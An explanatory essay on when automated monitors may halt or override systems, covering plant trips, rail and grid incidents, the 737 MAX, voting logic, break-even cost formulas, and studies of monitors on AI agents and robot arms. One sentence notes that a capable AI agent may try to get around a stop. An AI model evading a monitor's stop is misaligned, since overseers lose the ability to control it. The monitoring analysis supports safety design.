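# Rules for when an automated monitor may shut down or override another system

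## What automated monitors do and how a stop can cause harm

An automated monitor is a system that watches another system and can act on it without waiting for a person. Chemical plants, railways and nuclear reactors have relied on them for decades. Companies now also use them on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. An intervention is anything the monitor does to the watched system, from blocking a single step to shutting everything down. An intervention is drastic if it halts, disables or overrides a whole system, or is hard to undo.

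In the process industries, engineers call these monitors safety instrumented systems. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) works through a typical example. Three sensors measure the pressure in a pipeline, and once two of them read 48 bar, a controller closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow on its own. The controller doesn't need an operator's approval, so it responds quickly, but nobody checks for a mistake before the valves close. This is why designers set rules for such devices.

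A *false alarm* is a signal of danger when there is none, as when a detector mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*). If a false alarm triggers an automatic shutdown, process engineers call the result a *spurious trip*. A *miss* is a real danger that the monitor does not act on, or acts on too late. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a miss at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Alarms warned of high pressure, but control room staff misread them as a familiar condensate problem, and a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers. A badly set automatic threshold would have had the same result.

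An *overreaction* is an intervention that does more harm than a milder intervention or no intervention would have done. Halting a whole fleet of agents over one mistaken refund would be an overreaction, even though the mistake was real.

Designers limit overreaction mainly through preconditions and prohibitions. A *precondition* is something that must be true before the monitor may take a given action. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes a refinery steam plant whose trip is delayed so that the ordinary controls have time to recover from a minor failure. A *prohibition* is an action the monitor may not take in stated circumstances, however strong its evidence. Perez explains that on current railway carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out.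 Being stopped at a platform is the train's *safe state*, meaning a condition in which the stopped system does no harm and from which it can start again.

### From signal to restart

An intervention has five stages. The monitor receives a signal, judges whether it means danger, and takes an action that its rules permit. The action affects the system and whatever depends on it, and finally someone or something restarts the system. A disturbance on Britain's power grid on 9 August 2019 involved all five stages.

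Equipment on board two types of commuter train, the Class 700 and Class 717, monitored the frequency of the railway's electricity supply and treated anything under 49 Hz as a fault. According to the rail regulator, the ORR, the frequency fell from its nominal 50.0 Hz to 48.8 Hz in 16 seconds, stayed below 49.0 Hz for about 33 seconds, and returned to 50 Hz after 3 minutes and 36 seconds. The equipment responded with a complete shutdown within 200 milliseconds. The shutdown was meant to protect the trains' own electronics, according to the government report that Resilience First (2019) quotes.

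Drivers restarted half of the sixty stopped trains within ten minutes, but the other half had to wait for a technician with a laptop (Bialek 2019, Cambridge slides). The operator cancelled 371 trains and partly cancelled 220 more, and two of London's main stations closed for several hours on a Friday evening.

The frequency reading was accurate, so the fault lay in a later step. The Register (2020) gives 47.0 Hz as the lowest frequency that railway standards permitted before shutdown, while Bialek gives the operator's own figure as 48.5 Hz. The trains should have kept running by either figure, and most other trains on the network ran through the same dip without notable trouble. The other problem was that some drivers could not reverse the shutdown. If all of them had been able to, the disruption from the same mistaken judgement would have lasted ten minutes instead of an evening.

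### Escalators, plants and railways

The harm a stop does depends heavily on what is being stopped. Perez compares three older technologies, of which the escalator is the easy case. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. Anyone could see the danger without special knowledge, and stopping the escalator at once was plainly right.

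An escalator that stops abruptly for no reason can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. For ordinary stops, engineers use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually.

A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An operator or machine that cuts the power or closes a valve without regard to the state of the process may cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut a plant down in a set order. Lundteigen and Rausand mention the outlet valve of a production separator, the vessel in which an oil installation splits what comes out of the well. Closing this valve needlessly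 can itself create a hazard, because material may keep flowing into the vessel.

The order of steps also matters during a restart. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* reports that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and that half of those in refineries occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The five-to-one figure comes from 1992 loss data, and the present ratio may well differ. But startups and shutdowns still involve unfamiliar procedures and unusual conditions, and each needless trip adds a shutdown and a startup.

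Stopping a train can endanger the trains behind it, because they share the track. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver.

Modern signalling prevents most such collisions, but it can't stop a delay from spreading. RAIB's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators, describes how this happened at Lewisham in south-east London on 2 March 2018. Ice kept one train from drawing power. A signal then held the train behind it across a junction, the next train blocked another junction, and seven more could not move. After more than an hour in a crowded carriage without toilets, passengers began climbing down beside a live electric rail. Some trains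 stood for about four and a half hours. No one was seriously hurt, and no signal had malfunctioned. Holding a train at a red light is about as safe as a stop can be for that train, but the Chief Inspector concluded that "serious delays can themselves be a safety issue".

AI agents combine several of these difficulties. An agent's work runs through a model, software tools, cloud services and other companies' systems, so stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. Perez notes that a halted agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. A capable agent, unlike a train, may also try to get around the stop.

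### Fail-safe design and systems with no safe off position

The standard way to handle a failure in protective equipment is fail-safe design, in which a fault such as a cut wire or a loss of power pushes the system towards its safe state. Springs apply a lorry's brakes when the air pressure drops. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut lets them fall in and shut down the chain reaction. The same idea works for messages. Under the 1898 railway rules, a driver who heard a charge explode and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a sign of danger.

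A protection system can act when nothing is wrong with the process. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) describes this as a side effect of fail-safe design, since a system that shuts down on any loss of power or failed component will sometimes interrupt a healthy plant. Engineers disagree about how to classify such an event. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, counts a needless activation as a "safe failure". OREDA, a reliability database for the offshore oil industry, lists it as critical because of lost production, not danger.

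A shutdown is a safe failure only if the system is safe when off, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, are not. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it did so with immediate effect but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". Such a system has to keep working until it reaches a safe state, so designers rely on redundancy, such as several independent engines.

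Other systems can look safe when they are off but still be dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a loaded oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked out of the brakes, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. The Chemical Safety Board describes a similar but slower accident at a plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, where operators believed that a distillation column was isolated and on standby. Leaking steam kept heating the 1,200 gallons of chemical inside, and the column exploded five weeks after its shutdown.

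A designer who gives a monitor the power to stop a system needs to know what condition the stop leaves the system in and what keeps it there. If that condition depends on an engine running or a valve staying closed, it can end when the engine fails or someone opens the valve.

### Two ways for a stop to fail

A monitor can fail to act when it should or act when it shouldn't. Rules that make one failure rarer usually make the other more common, as Ye's pipeline shows. With two shutdown valves one behind the other, either can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also stop it by closing for no reason.

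Suppose, for illustration, that a single valve fails to close in one emergency out of 100 and closes needlessly once in ten years. If the two valves fail independently, the pair fails to stop the flow in only one emergency out of 10,000, but needless closures happen about once in five years.

If the valve closes only when two sensors with the same failure rates both report danger, needless trips become rare, because both sensors would have to go wrong at about the same time. Misses roughly double, to one in 50, because the valve stays open if either sensor fails to report danger. Adding another way to stop has the opposite effects. In practice, both calculations overstate reliability, because one cause, such as a shared calibration error, can make two components fail together. Ye's formulas for arrangements that require agreement include a separate term for these common causes.

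Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree lets the system tolerate one failed sensor, whether that sensor raises a false alarm or misses a real danger. A more accurate sensor can reduce both kinds of error. These options cost money and are not always available. With the same equipment, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The tradeoff between false alarms and misses is also less simple than the arithmetic suggests, because false alarms can themselves lead to misses. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust in a safety function, and that operators may then bypass it temporarily or permanently.

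### A company with 500 agents

A hypothetical company runs 500 AI agents on its customers' accounts. The agents answer queries, change orders and issue refunds. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, and it contains many separate actions. The company has 10,000 sessions a day, and two of them, or one in 5,000, are harmful. In a harmful session, an agent might send one customer's records to another or pay a refund to a fraudster. The average agent handles 20 sessions a day, so it has a harmful one about once in 250 days.

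The company's monitor reads the sessions as they run and has four interventions at its disposal:

- It can block an action, for example one refund, while the session carries on.
- It can pause a session, which leaves that customer waiting.
- It can revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to accounts. The model may go on producing text, but it can no longer reach those accounts, and all of that agent's work on them stops.
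- It can halt all 500 agents.

A miss here is a harmful session that runs to its end, and a false alarm flags one of the other 9,998 sessions. The damage from a false alarm depends on the intervention that follows. A blocked refund affects one customer, while a one-hour halt of the whole fleet interrupts or delays about 417 sessions if the work is spread evenly over the day. The average hour has about a one in twelve chance of containing any harmful session. The halt may also leave orders half changed, and it will not recall refunds the agents have already sent to the bank.

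## What a false alarm costs and when acting is worth it

The confidence required before a monitor stops another system should depend on how much harm a needless stop would cause and how much a justified stop would prevent. The harm from a needless stop is easier to measure because the stop leaves a record, whereas nobody can observe an accident that was prevented.

### The costs of a needless stop

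A plant loses production when it shuts down. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) estimates that an unnecessary shutdown costs a refinery or chemical plant hundreds of thousands of dollars, though this is an engineering firm's rough figure, not a measurement.

The US nuclear industry has better records, because operators report reactor trips to the regulator. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, counted 383 trips between January 2007 and July 2012. They examined 96 that a better design or process might have prevented, and traced 16 of these to the reactor protection system, which is the monitor. In eight of the 16, a component had already failed when technicians ran a routine test that put another part of the system into its tripped state. The system treated the combination as agreement that something was wrong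 and shut down the reactor.

A trip keeps a reactor off the grid for about two days, so the 16 trips add up to roughly 32 days of lost output from one reactor. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a page on an industry website, reports a much longer recovery, an average of 11 days to get back to 95% power. That average covers all emergency shutdowns over five years, including those that followed real faults.

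A stop can also do harm directly, and restarting adds risk, as the separator valve and the accidents during plant startups showed. Interventions can similarly make AI agents fail. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, called a critic, monitored other agents. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time by itself but only 38% of the time when the critic could undo its actions. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would have answered correctly straight away. After an intervention, the agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

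False alarms also take up people's time. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) reports that security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intruders, receive between 10,000 and 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false. Vallabhaneni and colleagues argue that these centres lose more money through wasted attention than through missed attacks. They also expect false alarms to lock legitimate users out of their accounts and to make engineers abandon the tool. They did not measure any of this, but the prediction about engineers fits Ye's warning that operators bypass a safety function that trips too often. The cost of an abandoned monitor is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on which real dangers come up while the monitor is off.

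IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, requires designers to estimate how often a system will activate needlessly and take the estimate into account. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the standard gives no method for doing so.

### The break-even probability

One way to do it is to put a price on both outcomes. Let C be the cost of a needless stop, L the amount that a justified stop saves, and p the probability that the alarm is real. On average, stopping gains p × L and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worth stopping if the gain is larger than the loss:

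p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

If C and L are equal, the monitor should act only when the alarm is more likely real than not. If a justified stop prevents 20 times as much harm as a needless one causes, the probability needed to act falls to 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A monitor can therefore be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. Escalators are an extreme case, because a gentle needless stop delays riders by a few seconds and a justified one may save a life.

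L covers only the harm that the stop prevents. If an agent has already sent a fraudulent refund to the bank, that money is not part of L. A justified stop also interrupts useful work, and the designer should subtract that loss from the saving. The rule uses averages, so a company that could not survive one very large loss may want a lower threshold than the formula gives.

### Two harmful sessions in 10,000

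The company with 500 agents has 10,000 sessions a day, of which two are harmful. Suppose its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it flags an average of 1.8 harmful sessions and about 50 of the 9,998 harmless ones, so only 3.5% of its roughly 52 daily alarms are real.

The percentage is so low because harmful sessions are so rare. Half a percent of a very large number of harmless sessions is far more than 90% of two harmful ones. Statisticians call the frequency of harm the *base rate*, and people who judge a monitor only by its error rates tend to forget it.

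Suppose that needlessly pausing a session costs $1,000, counting the customer's delay and the reviewer's time, and that pausing a harmful session saves $20,000. Pausing is then worth it only if the chance that the session is harmful exceeds 1,000 / 21,000, or 4.8%. Only 3.5% of flagged sessions are harmful, so an alarm alone does not justify a pause. If the company paused every flagged session, it would save $36,000 a day by stopping harmful sessions and lose about $50,000 a day on needless pauses.

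The company would do better to reduce false alarms, for instance by requiring a second sign of danger before pausing anything, than to make the monitor more sensitive. Even if the monitor caught both harmful sessions every day, the saving would rise only to $40,000, which would still not cover the cost of the false alarms. Pausing would break even if the monitor flagged about 0.36% of harmless sessions instead of the current 0.5%. Pausing on the same monitor's alarms would also be worthwhile if there were three harmful sessions a day instead of two, since about 5.1% of alarms would then be real.

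If needlessly halting the whole fleet costs $500,000 and a justified halt still saves $20,000, the threshold is 500,000 / 520,000, or 96%. No plausible improvement to this monitor would bring confidence in a single alarm close to that.

### When the loss could be catastrophic

A larger L lowers the threshold. Suppose one session could leak the records of every customer and cost the company $50 million. If a justified halt saved that much, the threshold for halting the fleet would fall from 96% to about 1%, and an alarm with a 3.5% chance of being real would justify a halt. With 52 alarms a day and an hour for each halt, the agents would spend about two-thirds of their time switched off.

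That calculation assumes that every harmful session would be a catastrophe, and most would not be. L should be the average saving over alarms that turn out to be real, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. But this average depends heavily on a catastrophe of a kind the company may never have seen.

When 3.5% of alarms are real, pausing a session becomes worthwhile once L passes roughly $27,800, which is $7,800 more than the original estimate. A chance of about 1 in 6,400 that a harmful session would cost $50 million is enough to close that gap. At two harmful sessions a day, that chance amounts to one such catastrophe about every nine years. A company should therefore pause on every alarm if it expects a catastrophe every five years, but not if it expects one every 20 years. It could not tell which estimate was better from two years without a catastrophe.

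C can be just as uncertain. Halting agents might leave a hospital's orders unfilled, and a small chance of serious harm from the halt pushes the threshold back up. A designer can justify almost any stop by considering only the worst case of not stopping, or rule it out by considering only the worst case of stopping. It makes sense to run the calculation with the lowest and highest believable values of C and L. If the decision changes across those values, the designer needs grounds other than the formula for the rule.

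### A likely failure is not always a preventable one

Two alarms that are equally likely to be real may call for different responses, though the rule is easiest to use if L is the same for every alarm. Zhang, Wan and colleagues studied this in *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), using agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point and then tried each option from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit.

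Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases, because the expert could still complete the task. Quitting was best in 48%, because nobody could complete the task and calling the expert would have been a waste. A more accurate probability does not help here. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted a confidence score to match the real frequency of failure, its average error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it got no better.

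Zhang and colleagues found that a monitor trained to predict the value of intervening made better choices than one trained to predict failure. Its average shortfall from the best available choice was 0.09, compared with 0.51. These tests used an ideal expert, so the researchers also tried 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over fewer tasks than one that reacted to predicted failure (35% against 48%), and more of its tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

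An alarm may also reflect the difficulty of the task more than the agent's behavior. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined predictors that use a coding agent's work so far to estimate whether it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictors reached about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed at the same problem reached 0.92.

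If a problem is too hard for the model, restarting the agent will probably produce another failure. A retry helps after what Shi and Assunção call a bad run, a failure on a problem that the same model solves on other attempts. Bad runs were common in a pilot with older models, where differences between repeated runs accounted for 42% of the variation in results. But current predictors can hardly tell a bad run from a hard problem, so they may estimate p quite well and still give little idea of L.

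Vasudev and colleagues turn the same concern into a test that a company can run before deploying a monitor. The company runs a sample of tasks with and without interventions and measures r, the share of failing tasks that the interventions rescue, and d, the share of successful tasks that they ruin. Intervening raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate without interventions is above d / (r + d). This has the same form as C / (C + L), with every task treated as equally valuable. The failure rate covers all tasks, not only those with an alarm, because r and d already reflect how often the monitor intervenes.

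In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the critic rescued about 12% of the failing tasks and ruined about 56% of the successful ones. Intervening would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time without the critic. It failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points, which is close to the smallest change the test could detect. On HotPotQA, where the agents failed less than half the time, none of the four versions of the critic raised any agent's average score.

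The critic was a good predictor, with an AUROC of 0.94. But one agent succeeded 57% of the time with no interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with random interventions at about the same rate. Most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting the agent at all.

### Robots that stop and start again

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to robots, where a stop has physical consequences. The experiments used two AI models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The arm had to grasp and move objects in a simulator, in a standard set of tasks called LIBERO-Spatial and altered versions called LIBERO-Plus. Each attempt was limited to 220 steps, and 262 of the 1,562 attempts failed, all because the robot ran out of time.

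The researchers saved the full state of the robot and its controller every eight or ten steps. They then reran the simulation several times from each of 10,083 of these points, for a total of 128,340 branches. In some branches the robot carried on. In others it followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, sometimes let go of the object, and pulled back before trying again. This let the researchers compare the results of the two responses from exactly the same situation.

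OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. By a deliberately cautious estimate, only 14 of those failures included a point where the robot would have had at least an even chance of success by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could either carry on or use the recovery routine. But in one test with a weakened version of the controller, the routine did worse than carrying on: 41 of 87 failures included such a point if the robot used the routine, compared with 51 if it carried on.

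The other possible response was to stop, reset the scene and start a new attempt. The researchers calculated its cost instead of simulating it. They counted one reset as one unit of cost and priced the robot's time so that a typical successful attempt cost 0.1 resets. From this they worked out the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is no more expensive than never intervening. In the notation used above, it is

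p / (1 − p) × d × L / C.

Here p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of those failures that the monitor catches. For the 500-agent company, the same formula gives the break-even rate of 0.36%.

Stopping a failing robot saves only the time it would have spent before reaching the limit. If k is the cost of one step, F the length of a failed attempt in steps, and A the step at which the alarm comes, the saving is L = k × (F − A).

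A false alarm costs one reset plus N, the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start, but it saves the steps that the interrupted attempt still needed. If that attempt would have succeeded at step S and the false alarm came at step B, the net cost is C = 1 + N − k × (S − B), where k is the cost of one step and a reset costs 1.

The following values are for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has not moved more than a centimetre between checks for some time.

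| Term | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| d | Share of failures that the monitor catches | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| k | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| F | Average length of a failed attempt, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| A | Average step of the alarm in a failed attempt | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| N | Average cost of completing a task without interventions, in resets | 0.297 | 0.255 |
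| S | Average step at which wrongly stopped attempts would have succeeded | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| B | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| | Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| | Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a justified stop saves about 0.09 resets and a needless one adds about 1.24. By the C / (C + L) rule, stopping is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 93%. About two-thirds of the monitor's alarms were real, far more than the 3.5% in the company example but still below that threshold. Compared with never intervening, using the monitor added 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

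Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the false-alarm rate above which stopping would lose money even if a detector caught every failure at the first step. It was between 2.0% and 3.3%, depending on the controller and on when the false alarms came. They had set their own monitors to a target of 5%, which is above that range.

Some monitors missed even this target. A small neural network that read OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% on new attempts and added about 0.5 resets per completed task. Another monitor compared several actions that π0.5 might take next and raised an alarm when they were inconsistent. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, but its estimated cost was slightly higher than the cost of never intervening.

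The monitors performed well by the usual standards. The researchers applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test conditions, and 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor. When they compared costs, however, none of the 15 combinations clearly improved on never intervening. The 75 results overlap, so they are not independent tests, but the contrast is large.

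This is partly because every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly. Limiting the comparison to the early part of each attempt lowered the movement monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. A plain timer that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT attempt at step 168 led to almost the same loss as never intervening, and a much smaller loss than the movement monitor.

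Stopping helped in some conditions. With the weakened controllers, which failed more often, the neural-network monitor reduced the total loss, measured in resets, in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. Using the recovery routine instead of a full reset also cut the extra loss from the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13. On the two main tests, though, with either response, no monitor had a clearly lower loss than never intervening.

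### What the robot model leaves out

The ceiling of 2.0% to 3.3% is not a general limit for monitors, because every failure in the experiments was a harmless timeout and a justified stop could save only time. A real robot might break something or hurt someone. On the OpenVLA-OFT figures, the movement monitor's benefits would have equaled its losses if each stop it made in a failing attempt had also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset, a modest amount for a machine that handles fragile objects.

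The relative weights given to attempts and resets were also assumptions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the weight of a typical successful attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the movement monitor produced a net loss throughout that range. They did not test a reset that took almost no effort, or one that could damage the equipment. Their model also gives each new attempt the average chance of success. Shi and Assunção's findings on coding agents suggest that this may be too simple, because a task that a system has already failed once may well be a hard one. All the LIBERO-Plus variants came from ten basic tasks, so the results may not carry over to other work.

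Restarting software can take much less effort than resetting a robot. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that abandons unpromising agent runs and begins again. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it reduced the amount of text the models processed and generated by 14.6% to 20.4%. The benefit was mainly in saved computation. Shi and Assunção report that restarting from scratch on the predictor's alarms raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

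## Preconditions: the evidence required before acting

Only 3.5% of the company's alarms are real, and pausing a session is worthwhile only if more than 4.8% are. A precondition can close a gap like this by requiring more evidence before the monitor acts. That evidence might be a second signal that agrees with the first, a check on the state of the watched system, a danger that persists, or many weak signs that add up over time. All of these remove false alarms, but they also let some real dangers through or delay the response to them.

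### Agreement between sensors

Process engineers use the term *voting* for rules about how many sensors must agree before a shutdown. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both must report danger, and in a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two of the three must.

Engineers compare these arrangements by their *spurious trip rate*, the number of needless shutdowns per year, and their *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that they do nothing in a real emergency. The standard approximations use four quantities:

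- s is the number of false alarms one sensor raises per year.
- f is the number of hidden faults one sensor develops per year, where a hidden fault would stop it from reporting a real danger.
- T is the time in years between tests, which reveal hidden faults.
- R is the time in years it takes to notice and repair a sensor that has raised a false alarm.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Probability of failure on demand |
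|---|---|---|
| One sensor | s | f × T / 2 |
| One-out-of-two | 2 × s | (f × T)² / 3 |
| Two-out-of-two | 2 × s² × R | f × T |
| Two-out-of-three | 6 × s² × R | (f × T)² |

The chance that a single sensor has a hidden fault grows from zero just after a test to about f × T just before the next, so the average is half of f × T. A two-out-of-two system trips needlessly only if one sensor raises a false alarm, which happens 2 × s times a year, and the other raises one before anyone has repaired the first. With three sensors, any of the three can raise the first false alarm and either of the other two can raise the second, which gives the factor of six. The formulas hold only while f × T and s × R are small.

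Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years and develops a hidden fault once in 50 years. Technicians test it every year, and a repair takes a week. A single sensor then shuts down the plant needlessly once in ten years and fails in one emergency out of 100, like the single valve in the earlier example.

As with the two valves, a one-out-of-two arrangement doubles the needless trips. It fails in one emergency out of 7,500, slightly more often than the earlier figure of 1 in 10,000, because both sensors reach their highest chance of being faulty at the same time, just before the yearly test. Requiring both sensors to agree doubles the misses but cuts needless trips to once in 2,600 years. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both problems rare, with a needless trip once in 870 years and a miss in one emergency out of 2,500.

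### Errors with a shared cause

Those figures leave out errors with a common cause, such as the same calibration mistake on every sensor. Engineers usually allow for them by assuming that a share c of all failures affects every sensor at once. This adds c × s to the spurious trip rate of any arrangement that requires agreement, and c × f × T / 2 to the failure probability of any arrangement that can otherwise tolerate a failed sensor.

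The following table shows the effect if c is 5%.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips, independent errors | Spurious trips, 5% shared | Misses, independent errors | Misses, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | once in 10 years | once in 10 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One-out-of-two | once in 5 years | once in 5 years | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Two-out-of-two | once in 2,600 years | once in 190 years | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
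| Two-out-of-three | once in 870 years | once in 160 years | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,100 |

With two-out-of-three voting, the 5% of failures that the sensors share accounts for about four-fifths of all needless trips. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared failures alone would trip the plant once in 200 years even if ten sensors had to agree. To reduce needless trips further, a designer has to make the sensors less alike, for example by combining a pressure reading with a temperature reading or by buying from different manufacturers.

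Many nuclear reactors use four channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. The fourth channel helps during maintenance, because if technicians take one channel out of the vote to test it, the other three still work as a two-out-of-three system. If the test instead puts that channel into its tripped state, one false alarm from another channel is enough to shut the reactor down. Quinn and colleagues found similar trips during routine tests.

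### A second check on the company's alarms

The company with 500 agents could also require a second check to agree with the monitor. Suppose that check confirms 90% of the 1.8 real alarms a day and only 5% of the 50 or so false ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, about 1.6 real alarms and 2.5 false ones remain each day, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 3.5% to about 39%.

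Pausing sessions is then clearly worthwhile. At the earlier prices, the company would save about $32,400 a day on harmful sessions and lose $2,500 on harmless ones, a gain of about $30,000 instead of a loss of $14,000. But it would also miss about one harmful session in five instead of one in ten.

It still could not justify halting the fleet, which required 96% confidence. One more check of the same quality would raise the share of real alarms to 92%, and another would raise it above 99%, but only if all the checks were fully independent.

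The two checks' errors are unlikely to be independent. The monitor and the second check might both read the agent's own summary of its work, and a badly written summary of a routine refund could mislead both. If one false alarm in five had a shared cause like this, the second check would confirm 12 false alarms a day instead of 2.5, and only 12% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The company would gain more from checking different evidence, such as the payment records, than from a second reading of the same text.

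### Confirming the state of the system

A reading can indicate danger in one state of a system and be normal in another. Reactor designers handle this with *permissive signals*, which enable or block particular trips depending on the reactor's state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual for Westinghouse reactors describes a numbered series of them.

For example, one trip shuts a reactor down if its power goes above about 25%. This protects the plant during startup, when power should be low and a sudden rise indicates a problem. If the trip stayed active, the reactor could never reach full power. So once two of four detectors show more than about 10% power, a permissive signal called P-10 allows the operators to block the trip. When power drops below that level, the block clears automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore the protection for the next startup.

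Other permissives change how much evidence a trip requires. In a Westinghouse reactor, the protection system monitors the water flow in each of several cooling loops. Below about 10% power, loss of flow doesn't trip the reactor, because so little heat needs removing. Above that level, the reactor trips if two loops lose flow. Above a second, higher level, which differs between plants, it trips if even one loop does. The evidence required therefore falls as power rises and a missed loss of flow becomes more harmful.

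A permissive signal is also a measurement and can be wrong. A false one might leave the plant without a trip it needs, and nobody would notice until an emergency. This is why P-10 depends on several detectors.

For the company's agents, confirming the state means rechecking the facts immediately before acting. Between the alarm and the intervention, the session may have ended, a person may have approved the refund, or the agent may have got partway through changing an order. Pausing the session would achieve nothing in the first two cases. In the third, the monitor might do better to wait a few seconds until the change is complete.

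### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose seemed to be pointing too high relative to the airflow. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the wing flaps were up and the autopilot was off, but it did not require the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the nose to agree, and it used only one of them at a time.

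On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) attributes the error to miscalibration during an earlier repair. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

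On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor never showed more than about 15, according to the investigators' preliminary report (2019). MCAS again acted on the left sensor, and all 157 people on board died. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault on both flights.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, required changes to MCAS in a November 2020 airworthiness directive. MCAS now uses both sensors. If their readings differ by more than a set amount, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and tells the pilots. MCAS can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't act again until the angle returns to a low value. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so the pilots can always control pitch with the control column alone.

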